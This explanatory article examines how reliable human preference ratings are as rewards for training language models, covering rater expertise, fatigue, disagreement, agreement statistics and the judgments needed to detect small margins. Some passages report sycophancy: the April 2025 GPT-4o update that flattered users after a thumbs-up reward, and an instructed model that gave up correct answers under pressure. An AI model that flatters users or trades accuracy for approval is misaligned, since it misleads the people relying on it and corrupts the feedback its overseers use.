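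Asking crowdworkers to declare their own expertise didn't help identify better raters. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's question about expertise didn't make clear that they meant linguistics. The students may also have been more attentive, so their training may not explain the whole gap.

Crowdworkers also did poorly in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. Their chance-corrected agreement with the original human coders averaged 0.199, against 0.329 for AI models. Ambiguous texts can't fully explain the crowdworkers' low figure, because the AI models scored higher on the same texts. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found similarly low agreement among 468 crowdworkers who assessed chatbot responses, and its researchers suggest that limited knowledge or time may be the cause.

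Even qualified raters can struggle to tell complex outputs apart. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate-level expertise compared AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 70% if the pairs were equally hard. Both figures are rough because the study used only ten pairs.

More experience doesn't necessarily help. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers with four to seven years of practice picked the higher quality level 74.3% of the time, while those with at least 20 years did so 55.7% of the time, though there were only seven lawyers in the senior group. They may also have seen the difference but disagreed with the researchers' idea of quality, for instance by preferring a shorter memo.

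Developers don't always match raters to subjects they know. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that, under new guidance, contractors rating Google's Gemini model could no longer skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. They had to rate the parts they understood and note what knowledge they lacked. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. A rater who knows no medicine can judge an answer's formatting, but an overall preference based on formatting is weak evidence of which medical answer is better.

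Some rating projects don't ask for thorough fact-checking. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, contractors on the project score several versions of a response from one to seven. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that they flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy. Other teams may check accuracy more thoroughly, but if two responses differ only in a subtle factual error, these scores are unlikely to favour the correct one.

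### Fatigue and careless work

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students as they labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the work went on, which may mean they were paying less attention.

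Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the drift in label quality. Later batches coincided with coursework deadlines, and in those batches the three students labelled the same tweets further apart in time. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Speed made no measurable difference. The study had only three students and its task involved no preferences, so it is better evidence that quality can drift during a long project than that fatigue causes the drift.

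Changing instructions can also make reviewers disagree. Tom's Hardware reported that a Project Lily reviewer said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Two careful reviewers working from different versions of the guidelines could prefer different responses, and their disagreement would look like noise in the combined data.

Some raters don't try to judge the outputs. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports contractors' accounts of colleagues losing their jobs for using AI to do the work. If a rater lets an AI model choose, the rating may look careful and consistent but record no human preference. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. This is one anonymous account, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

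Careless raters probably do less damage when they choose at random than when they reverse their judgments. If raters normally pick the better output 76% of the time, replacing a tenth of their judgments with random choices lowers the rate to 73%, while reversing that tenth lowers it to 71%. Collecting more judgments can make up for either kind of error, but close pairs are affected most because they already need many judgments.

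In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that sustained stress changes which outputs people prefer. If the changes varied randomly between raters, they would add noise that would average out over many judgments. But if many raters worked under the same stressful conditions and shifted in the same direction, more judgments would not remove the shift, and the reward model would learn it as though it were a real preference.

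A proposed audit includes five testable predictions and a pilot study, but no data have been collected yet. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content. Much less is known about those who compare ordinary chatbot answers, although the same people may do both jobs.

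## What an even split between raters means

When ten people compare two answers and five prefer each, the answers may be equally good. The raters may instead have missed a real difference, wanted different things, or had no preference until they were asked. These situations call for different rewards, but an even vote pulls the two answers' scores together in all of them.

### Four explanations for one vote

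*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer takes 356 words and lists factors to consider, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose ten raters split evenly between them.

If both answers help users equally, they should get equal scores, so that training favours neither.

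Suppose ten raters split evenly between a long answer and a short one, and none of them noticed that the long answer falsely claims silver never tarnishes. The short answer deserves the higher score, but ten more votes from similar raters would probably split the same way. The developer needs someone who checks the facts.

The raters may instead have strong but opposite preferences, with five wanting a quick reply and five wanting help with the choice. Equal scores would be wrong here too, since each user clearly prefers one response. The reward should depend on what the particular user wants. If the policy cannot know that, a short answer that offers to give more detail might deserve a higher score than either response.

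Raters who have never thought about how long such an answer should be may choose whichever one catches their eye, and choose the other tomorrow. An even split between them is therefore not evidence that the answers are equal. The developer should leave the pair out and base the scores on comparisons where people have views.

Asking the same people again helps separate these cases. People with opposite wishes will mostly repeat their choices, while people who are improvising, or who face two equal answers, will often switch. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice, which hides the split. Even a clear majority can arise by chance, since one answer wins by 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases when five raters each choose at random.

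### Opposed preferences in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues measured how often raters were divided in two datasets. They counted a pair of answers as divided if raters favoured opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs, and 39% of the pairs were divided. For HelpSteer2, the researchers compared the raters' scores for the two answers in about 12,000 pairs, including contested pairs that the public release leaves out, and 24% were divided. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in only 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

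These shares alone do not show that people want different things. If four raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time and cannot declare a tie, at least one will disagree with the others on 68% of pairs from noise alone. The comparison is loose, since MultiPref allowed ties and the count left out pairs with only slight preferences. Still, any claim about what causes the disagreement needs separate evidence.

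For that evidence, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. The most common were:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
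| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One request told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other began to act as one. The request could sensibly be read either way.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste or unclear requests rather than from mistakes. This is plausible, but they judged the causes themselves and agreed with each other only moderately. Almost any two answers differ in length, so they could attribute a split to length even when something else caused it. It would help to know how often length differed in pairs on which raters agreed. The data also contain no repeat judgments, so a rater who seems to prefer short answers may have had no settled view about length. If one answer contains an error that some raters missed or excused, the split hides a real difference in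 quality.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on both datasets and measured the gap between the scores each model gave to the two answers in new pairs. For a model that predicted HelpSteer2's five-point scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. The model therefore favoured one answer in a divided pair about 78% as strongly as it favoured the preferred answer when raters agreed.

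The researchers slightly overstate the case when they conclude that reward models treat pairs on which raters were divided much like pairs on which they agreed. They averaged the absolute values of the gaps, so prediction errors alone keep the average above zero, and even pairs that most raters had scored as ties had a gap of 0.86. Measured from that baseline, the gap for divided pairs is about halfway from ties to agreement, and the gap for strongly divided pairs is about two thirds of the way.

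A small gap between scores is also a poor sign that raters were divided. If a developer compared a strongly divided pair with another pair and guessed that the one with the smaller gap was the divided one, the guess would be right 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the reward model, which is no better than chance. Reward models that predict a range of ratings for each answer did better, but the best reached only 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. With an ordinary reward model, a policy may learn to give everyone the long answer about necklaces because slightly more raters liked long answers, and the developer would have no warning from the scores.

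An AI model acting as judge had a similar fault. It named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs on which raters were divided and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. On ambiguous requests, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant. Asking can be the better response when people want different things, and using such scores as a reward would discourage it.

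### Ratings without a settled view

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels do not express a preference. Some raters construct a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Others hold no view (a "non-attitude") and answer only because the task requires it. Labels also mean little when raters misread the task or find it confusing. The researchers' diagnostics test whether a judgment survives changes that should not matter, such as asking again later, rewording the item, or reversing the order of two outputs. A person's answers to related items should also be consistent.

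In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude. In another case, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

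The researchers classed 25 of 44 such cases, or 57%, as non-attitudes. But they had selected the 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't use the 57% to estimate how many of PRISM's labels don't reflect a preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion of what people can have views about. A rater who had a firm view but moved the slider carelessly would produce the same scores.

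Their other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts chosen to divide them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and were within 15 points in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Wording can evidently change a label, though most raters here gave similar scores to both versions.

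Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding the most inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts and shifted average harm ratings by over 13 points. Both figures appear to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. The average for all raters lies between the two, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

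The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published figure is probably the sum of these, 28 prompts or 18.7%. Even the 11.3% needs to be compared with the effect of removing half of the raters at random, which would also change some verdicts on prompts chosen to be divisive.

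How the researchers identified inconsistent raters matters more than either figure. For this analysis, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, without using repeated or reworded prompts. They then divided this by the variation expected from prompts drawn at random from the same person's ratings. Giving a mild privacy question a 10 and a serious breach a 90 raises a person's measured inconsistency, even if they would give the same scores again next week, while giving both a 95 does not. The filter may therefore favour strict raters over those who distinguish carefully between degrees of harm.

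That could explain why the raters who counted as consistent also gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. But if the lenient raters hold their views just as firmly, the filter removes a point of view rather than noise. Li and colleagues found that traits such as education and experience of toxic content help explain disagreement about these prompts, so at least some of it seems to reflect real differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict inconsistency, so although the filter would make the panel stricter, it seems unlikely to exclude any obvious demographic group.

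Showing all the raters the same prompts again a few weeks later would be a fairer test. If the lenient raters changed their scores much more than the strict ones, that would be a good reason to give the lenient raters' scores less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model.

### Answers that many people rate equally

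Most datasets contain too few judgments per item to show that people really value two answers equally. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments per item, using 50 open-ended requests. People scored 750 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs, giving 18,750 scores and 12,500 comparisons.

Ratings from 25 people can distinguish answers that have the same average. An answer averages 3 if all 25 people give it a 3, but also if twelve give it a 1, twelve give it a 5, and one gives it a 3. Everyone finds the first answer mediocre, while nearly half find the second excellent and just as many find it useless.

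Jiang and colleagues used the average rating as the measure of shared quality and checked how closely the scores of six reward models and four AI judges tracked it. The correlation was lower among answers with similar average ratings and among answers on which raters disagreed most. They conclude that these models are poorly calibrated where people like several answers equally well or disagree about them.

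Part of the drop is arithmetic, because correlations shrink when the range of quality is narrower, even if the model's errors stay the same size. For example, a correlation of 0.60 would fall to about 0.35 if the human averages were half as spread out. The most disputed answers probably have a narrow range of averages, because scores spread across the whole scale tend to average near the middle.

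Correlations also cannot show whether a reward model gives equal scores to equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 0.86 between the scores of tied answers, which is more direct evidence that it often does not. However, ties among three to five raters are less reliable evidence of equal quality than 25 ratings would be.

### Clear ratings on the wrong ground

Ratings can also show a clear preference for the system that does the job less well. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested two versions of an AI writing assistant on 297 workers. One was an ordinary chat panel beside a document. The other asked users to specify their reader, message and goal, then plan the piece, before it wrote a draft.

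Users of the more demanding version wrote better briefs but rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. An AI judge scored their briefs 0.089 points higher on a scale of 1 to 4, while people who rated 52 of the briefs put the difference at 0.44.

They may have had good reason, since they spent 28 minutes on the task instead of 16, found it more mentally demanding, and could fairly decide that a modest gain in quality was not worth the effort. The human raters may also have overestimated that gain, because they saw the formatting and the demanding version tended to produce more headings. Each user had tried only one version when they rated it, so none of them knew how their brief would have turned out with the other. But a developer who wanted better writing and used these helpfulness ratings as the reward would be training towards the version that produced worse briefs.

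Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar conflict between accuracy and approval. They gave the same language model different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The model finished with the correct answer 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and 59.6% of the time with no special instructions. But participants were less satisfied with the more accurate version, rating it 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions.

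A third version, instructed to agree with users even at the expense of the facts, scored only 8.7% on the same test. Its satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version without special instructions. Users evidently disliked something about the more accurate assistant, but no one could tell from their ratings that the third version would abandon nearly every correct answer under pressure. Users had little chance to notice this, since the policy questions had no correct answers. The more accurate version's tone may also have put them off, because its instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree.

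OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so they may have been only part of the cause. A shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

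Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and OpenAI trusted the trial. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people was likely to do well in the trial, and a larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

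## Measuring how much a set of ratings can resolve

Before using ratings as a reward, a developer can check how small a difference in quality the ratings reveal. Dataset makers usually publish a figure for rater agreement, but agreement can be high even when raters distinguish poorly between good outputs, and low even when they distinguish between them fairly well. Other measures are closer to what a developer needs, though each misses some problems.

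### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of judgments that match, so it depends on what counts as a match. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean speakers scored AI responses from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer. Their scores were identical 52.2% of the time and one point apart another 30.7%. The researchers counted both as agreement, for a total of 82.9%. But two people scoring at random would match exactly 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time.

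Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own mix of marks but assigned them at random. Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead, and it can handle missing ratings and any number of raters:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

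Both give odd results near the top of a scale. Suppose two raters each give the top mark to 90% of answers and agree on 84% of them. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.11. If each gave the top mark to half of the answers, the same 84% agreement would produce a kappa of 0.68. James mentions Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.80 in the first case. For a training reward, the low kappa is the better guide, because each rater gives a lower mark to 10% of the answers but only 2% of the answers get a lower mark from both.

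However, a low kappa doesn't prove that raters are careless. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the original paper on that dataset's scores, reports a kappa of 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4 and were about half as spread out as helpfulness scores. A rough calculation from those spreads suggests that raters differed by no more points on coherence than on helpfulness, and that the kappa for coherence was lower because its scores varied less.

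Kappa, like raw agreement, understates raters' accuracy in comparisons. If all pairs are equally hard and raters pick the better output with probability p, kappa is about (2p − 1)². In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), people judged which of two stories was more like a third, and alpha was 0.33. The researchers estimate that each person was right 78% of the time, and that two people who agreed were right almost 92% of the time.

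The HelpSteer papers use weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. This suits graded scores but can be misleading for comparisons. On NVIDIA's preference scale, which runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, "slightly better" for one answer is two points from "slightly better" for the other, and also two points from "much better" for the same answer. Both disagreements carry the same penalty, but only the first changes which answer wins. A high weighted kappa may therefore reflect agreement on the clear pairs and show little about agreement on the close ones.

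### Variation between outputs

The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the outputs themselves:

ICC = output variance / (output variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance arises because some people score everything higher than others do. One version of the statistic leaves this variance out, which is appropriate when every rater scores every output, because a strict rater then lowers all the scores equally. In most training data, different people score different outputs, so the statistic must include it.

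Averaging several raters improves reliability. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*PainterBench* (2026) calculates rater reliability for an earlier set of 11,075 drawings that people rated for creativity. One rater's reliability was 0.39, and the average of eight raters reached 0.84. To reach 0.75, a researcher needs 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, where ρ is the reliability of one rater. Here that rounds up to five.

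These figures apply only to outputs that vary in quality as much as the ones tested. If the variance in output quality equals the variance of the raters' noise, one rater has a reliability of 0.5 and three reach 0.75. If training then cuts the standard deviation of output quality to a quarter of its earlier value while rater noise stays the same, one rater's reliability falls to 0.06 and it takes 48 raters to reach 0.75. A developer should therefore measure reliability on outputs from the current policy, because a high figure on a mixture of good and bad outputs may not hold for high-reward outputs alone.

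### Repeated items and planted differences

Repeat judgments, which help to separate inconsistent raters from raters who want different things, also give a measure of reliability. For scores, the reliability of one person's average over k attempts is:

output variance / (output variance + variance between repeats / k)

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to AI essay graders and describes it as measuring consistency, not correctness. A rater who always misses the same error will look perfectly reliable. Human raters may also remember their first answer, so asking them again after a few minutes can overstate their consistency.

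To measure correctness, a developer can plant pairs with a known difference, such as an answer and a copy with one false date. Accuracy is the share of planted pairs on which the rater picks the better answer, with a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of pairs)

With 100 pairs and 76% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a check in which researchers inserted fake error marks into translation data. Most raters spotted and deleted the fake marks, but a minority kept about 80% of them. Averaging over all the raters would have made that minority hard to see.

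Planted errors test only whether raters can detect the kinds and sizes of difference that the developer thought to plant. Raters who catch every false date may still miss a weak argument, so the checks should include subtle differences as well as obvious ones.

### Models of individual raters

Item response models estimate the quality of the outputs and the habits of the raters together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a common version, the many-facet Rasch model. It describes how likely a rater is to choose category k over the one below it:

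log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τk

Here θ is the output's latent quality, δ is the difficulty of earning a high mark on the question, α is the rater's severity and τk is the threshold for category k. Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give an output a 4 or a 5. A rater one unit stricter, choosing between those two scores, gives the 4 about 73% of the time. The model adjusts for severity, so an output's estimated quality isn't lower just because a strict rater scored it.

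The basic version assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes generalised versions that, in simplified form, multiply the right-hand side by a separate discrimination value for each rater. If one output is a unit better than another, the odds of the higher category are 7.4 times as large for a rater with a discrimination of 2, and 1.6 times as large for a rater with a discrimination of 0.5. A rater with a discrimination near zero gives much the same marks whatever the quality. Most of these models still assume that a rater's severity and consistency stay the same throughout a project, which may not hold if raters tire.

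The model can also test whether the steps of a scale mean different things. The hate-speech dataset that Sachdeva and Boudol studied had nine questions with five options each. For human raters, the measurement worked better after researchers merged options, which left four of the questions with only two. When nine AI models answered the original questions, their thresholds for the question about violence were out of order, so some options were never the most likely choice at any level of severity. Alpha for that question was still 0.758, which shows that raters can agree well on a scale even when its thresholds are out of order.

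*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the Rasch model to ratings of summaries and reports a statistic that comes close to what a developer needs:

separation reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the quality estimates / variance of the estimates)

A value near 1 means that the outputs differ by much more than the measurement error. Like the intraclass correlation, the value falls when the outputs are more alike. If every rater overlooks the same false claim, the model will score the flawed output too highly. Raters must also have some outputs in common, because otherwise the model cannot distinguish a strict rater from a weak set of outputs. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters, and the same people rarely rated the same sets of items.

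### How filtering changes kappa

The table below lists kappas for helpfulness and overall preference in the HelpSteer datasets. They run from 0.389 to 0.890, mostly because the researchers kept different ratings:

| Judgments | What the calculation kept | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| | Three closest ratings, after better guidelines and checks | 0.706 |
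| | The same, without items whose ratings spanned more than 2 points | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences worked out from scores | All ratings, including contested pairs | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 comparisons | Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| | Three closest preferences, if within 2 points | 0.843 |
| | The same, without pairs that averaged zero | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3 comparisons | Three closest preferences, if within 2 points | 0.890 |

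The 0.389 comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis included the contested pairs. They apparently calculated kappa on the difference between each rater's two helpfulness scores, which is usually less reliable than either score because it contains the errors in both. The dataset's makers calculated their 0.791 on single scores, after they and their vendor had discarded about half of all annotations. The 0.389 is therefore most fairly compared with the 0.465 from the initial collection.

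Clearer guidelines and the removal of untrusted raters may have improved the remaining scores. But selecting the ratings that agree most raises kappa even if nothing has improved. If three people choose at random among the six options on the preference scale, and a developer keeps only the pairs on which their choices lie within two points of each other, 28% of the pairs remain, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. If five people choose at random and the developer keeps the three closest choices, the two-point rule cannot remove any pairs, because at least three people must favour the same answer and the options favouring one answer span only two points.

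The kappa of 0.489 before filtering shows that the HelpSteer2 raters weren't choosing at random. The figures after filtering mainly show that the filter worked. To judge how well raters discriminate, a developer needs the kappa from before filtering and the share of pairs removed.

In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues compare that dataset's kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure leaves out pairs whose ratings average zero, while the HelpSteer3 figure includes them, so the comparable HelpSteer2 figure is 0.843, reported before those pairs were removed. HelpSteer3's preferences are also stronger on average, except in the multilingual part, where another vendor's raters hedged more and kappa was 0.857. Wang and colleagues suggest that the main vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. That would spread the ratings out and could raise kappa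 without the raters perceiving more.

### How many judgments a margin needs

When the aim is to find out which of two systems people prefer, a developer can calculate the number of comparisons in advance. Suppose a share ½ + d of people prefer system A, so d is the preference margin, and n people each make one comparison. For small margins, the standard error of the observed share is about 1/(2√n). A test at the 5% level detects a difference if the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. To pass that point 90% of the time, the true share must lie a further 1.28 standard errors beyond it:

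d = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4d²) ≈ 2.63 / d²

Halving a preference's margin over an even split quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. A 60–40 preference, which has a margin of 0.10, takes about 263 judgments. A 56–44 preference (0.06) takes about 731, and a 55–45 preference (0.05) takes about 1,052.

The formula assumes independent judgments. If every pair of judgments has correlation c, perhaps because the raters share a habit, then n judgments are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. This never exceeds 1/c, however large n is. A correlation of just 0.001 therefore limits the study to the equivalent of 1,000 independent judgments, which is too few to detect a margin of 0.05 with 90% power.

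Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the formula to four sets of human votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors choose between two models' answers to their own prompts, while MT-Bench uses a fixed list of prompts. Pick-a-Pic contains votes on AI-generated images, and voters on BigCodeArena can run the code they are comparing. The last column below applies 2.63/d² to the median margin among the close comparisons:

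| Votes | Comparisons | Margin of 0.10 or less | Median margin among these | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 model pairs | 17.6% | 0.072 | 510 |
| MT-Bench | 15 model pairs | 20.0% | 0.037 | 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 model pairs on single prompts | 14.2% | 0.045 | 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 model pairs | 41% | 0.049 | 1,100 |

Lee's summary gives at least 500 judgments for margins of up to 0.10. That figure applies to the median close pair on Chatbot Arena, but a margin of exactly 0.10 needs only 263. Most comparisons were much easier, as the median margin across all 34 Arena pairs was 0.321, which takes about 26 judgments.

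The image and code percentages are rough because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, the standard error is 0.16, so chance can easily make a clear preference look close, or the reverse. The Arena pairs had at least 200 votes each, but only six were close.

Lee argues that fixed prompts make differences easier to detect, and reports that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. This evidence is weak because almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models. The Arena figure therefore includes disagreement between voters that MT-Bench partly averages out. The median margin was also slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 0.285.

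### Ties, pilot studies and clever allocation

The formula counts only decisive votes, meaning votes for one side or the other. Lee found that ties made up 11.4% of votes for the median Arena pair and 21.1% for the median close pair, so ties are more common in the comparisons that already need the most votes. At a tie rate of 21.1%, a developer who needs 731 decisive votes has to collect about 930 in total.

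Lee suggests planning a study by first collecting 30 to 100 decisive votes and putting the observed margin into the formula. If 56% of 50 votes favor one system, the formula gives an estimate of 731 judgments for the full study. But with 50 votes, the standard error of that share is 7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. A pilot of this size can rule out a very large difference, but it can't show whether the full study needs 300 judgments or 3,000.

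A difference between two systems takes fewer judgments to detect on the prompts where they differ most. Suppose people prefer one system by a margin of 0.30 on one of ten equally common kinds of prompt and have no preference on the others. The overall margin is 0.03, which takes about 2,900 judgments to detect. About 30 would be enough on the one kind of prompt where people have a preference, not counting the work of finding it. The developer would then know that the systems differ, but not whether the difference matters much overall.

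If the margin is 0.03 on every kind of prompt, searching for a more informative kind wastes votes. Lee proved that when the difference is spread out like this, no allocation of votes can substantially beat giving each kind of prompt its usual share. In tests on existing votes, a method that first looked for informative prompts brought no average gain on Chatbot Arena, but it raised the average chance of detecting a difference on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1%.

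### More raters or more items

With 1,000 judgments, one could rate 1,000 items once each or 100 items ten times each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, compared such choices by simulation. Its simulated labels were based on real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety, offensive language and jobs. The study simulated two models, one that labelled items just as people would and one that added random noise. It then checked how many labels it took to show that the first was better, using up to 500 per item.

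The answer depended on how they scored the models. When they compared each model's majority label with the human majority, one label per item was usually best, and the toxicity data needed 2,500 labels in total. When they compared the full spread of opinions, 1,000 labels were enough, with 120 on each item. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that one to five raters per item are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

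That advice doesn't apply to every comparison. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many twice. The second result is what one would expect when the aim is to rank systems by their average score. For N items with K ratings each:

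variance of the average = item variance / N + rater noise variance / (N × K)

With a fixed budget, N × K is constant, so collecting more ratings per item means rating fewer items. This increases the first term and doesn't change the second. Repeated ratings are worth paying for when the developer wants to know how opinions on an item vary, or how good that particular item is.

The same team later found, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), that ignoring raters' identities makes studies look more precise than they are. When they resampled real ratings while keeping together batches of comments judged by the same people, the number of toxicity labels needed for the majority-label test rose from 500 to 2,500. None of this work used preferences between good outputs, and the 2025 simulations have not been tested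 on newly collected data, so the exact numbers may not transfer to reward data.

### Ranking systems and rewarding outputs

A developer comparing two systems can use 731 different prompts with one judgment each, because all the votes count towards the same question. A training reward has to separate two particular outputs for one prompt. If 56% of people would prefer the first output, detecting that with the same confidence takes about 731 judgments of that one pair, and votes on other prompts don't count. Ten thousand such pairs would need more than 7 million judgments. The usual three to five judgments per pair are too few to show which output more people prefer, since with a 56% preference, a majority of five would favour the more popular output only 61% of the time.

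Two systems can get close overall results even when raters clearly prefer one output on every prompt. For example, if everyone prefers one system's answers on half of the prompts and the other's on the rest, the systems tie. Of Lee's four datasets, only the image votes include margins for individual prompts.

A reward model learns from many pairs, so training doesn't require certainty about each one. If better answers often share a feature, such as a clear explanation, thousands of unreliable votes can still show that people value it. But if an answer is better for a reason specific to its prompt, the only evidence may be the three to five votes on that pair.

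## What the reward model learns from close calls

Suppose a worked example makes an answer slightly better, and raters prefer the answer with the example 60% of the time. Each label then has a 40% chance of being wrong. But out of 1,000 such comparisons, about 600 will favour the answer with the example, with a margin of error of about 30, so a reward model can learn to score that answer higher every time. It will then pick the better answer far more reliably than the raters did, but it will match only about 60% of new labels because the other 40% are wrong.

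There is a hint of this in Anthropic's 2022 study. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the largest reward model slightly more often than with the crowdworkers whose labels had trained it. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

### How much random error training can absorb

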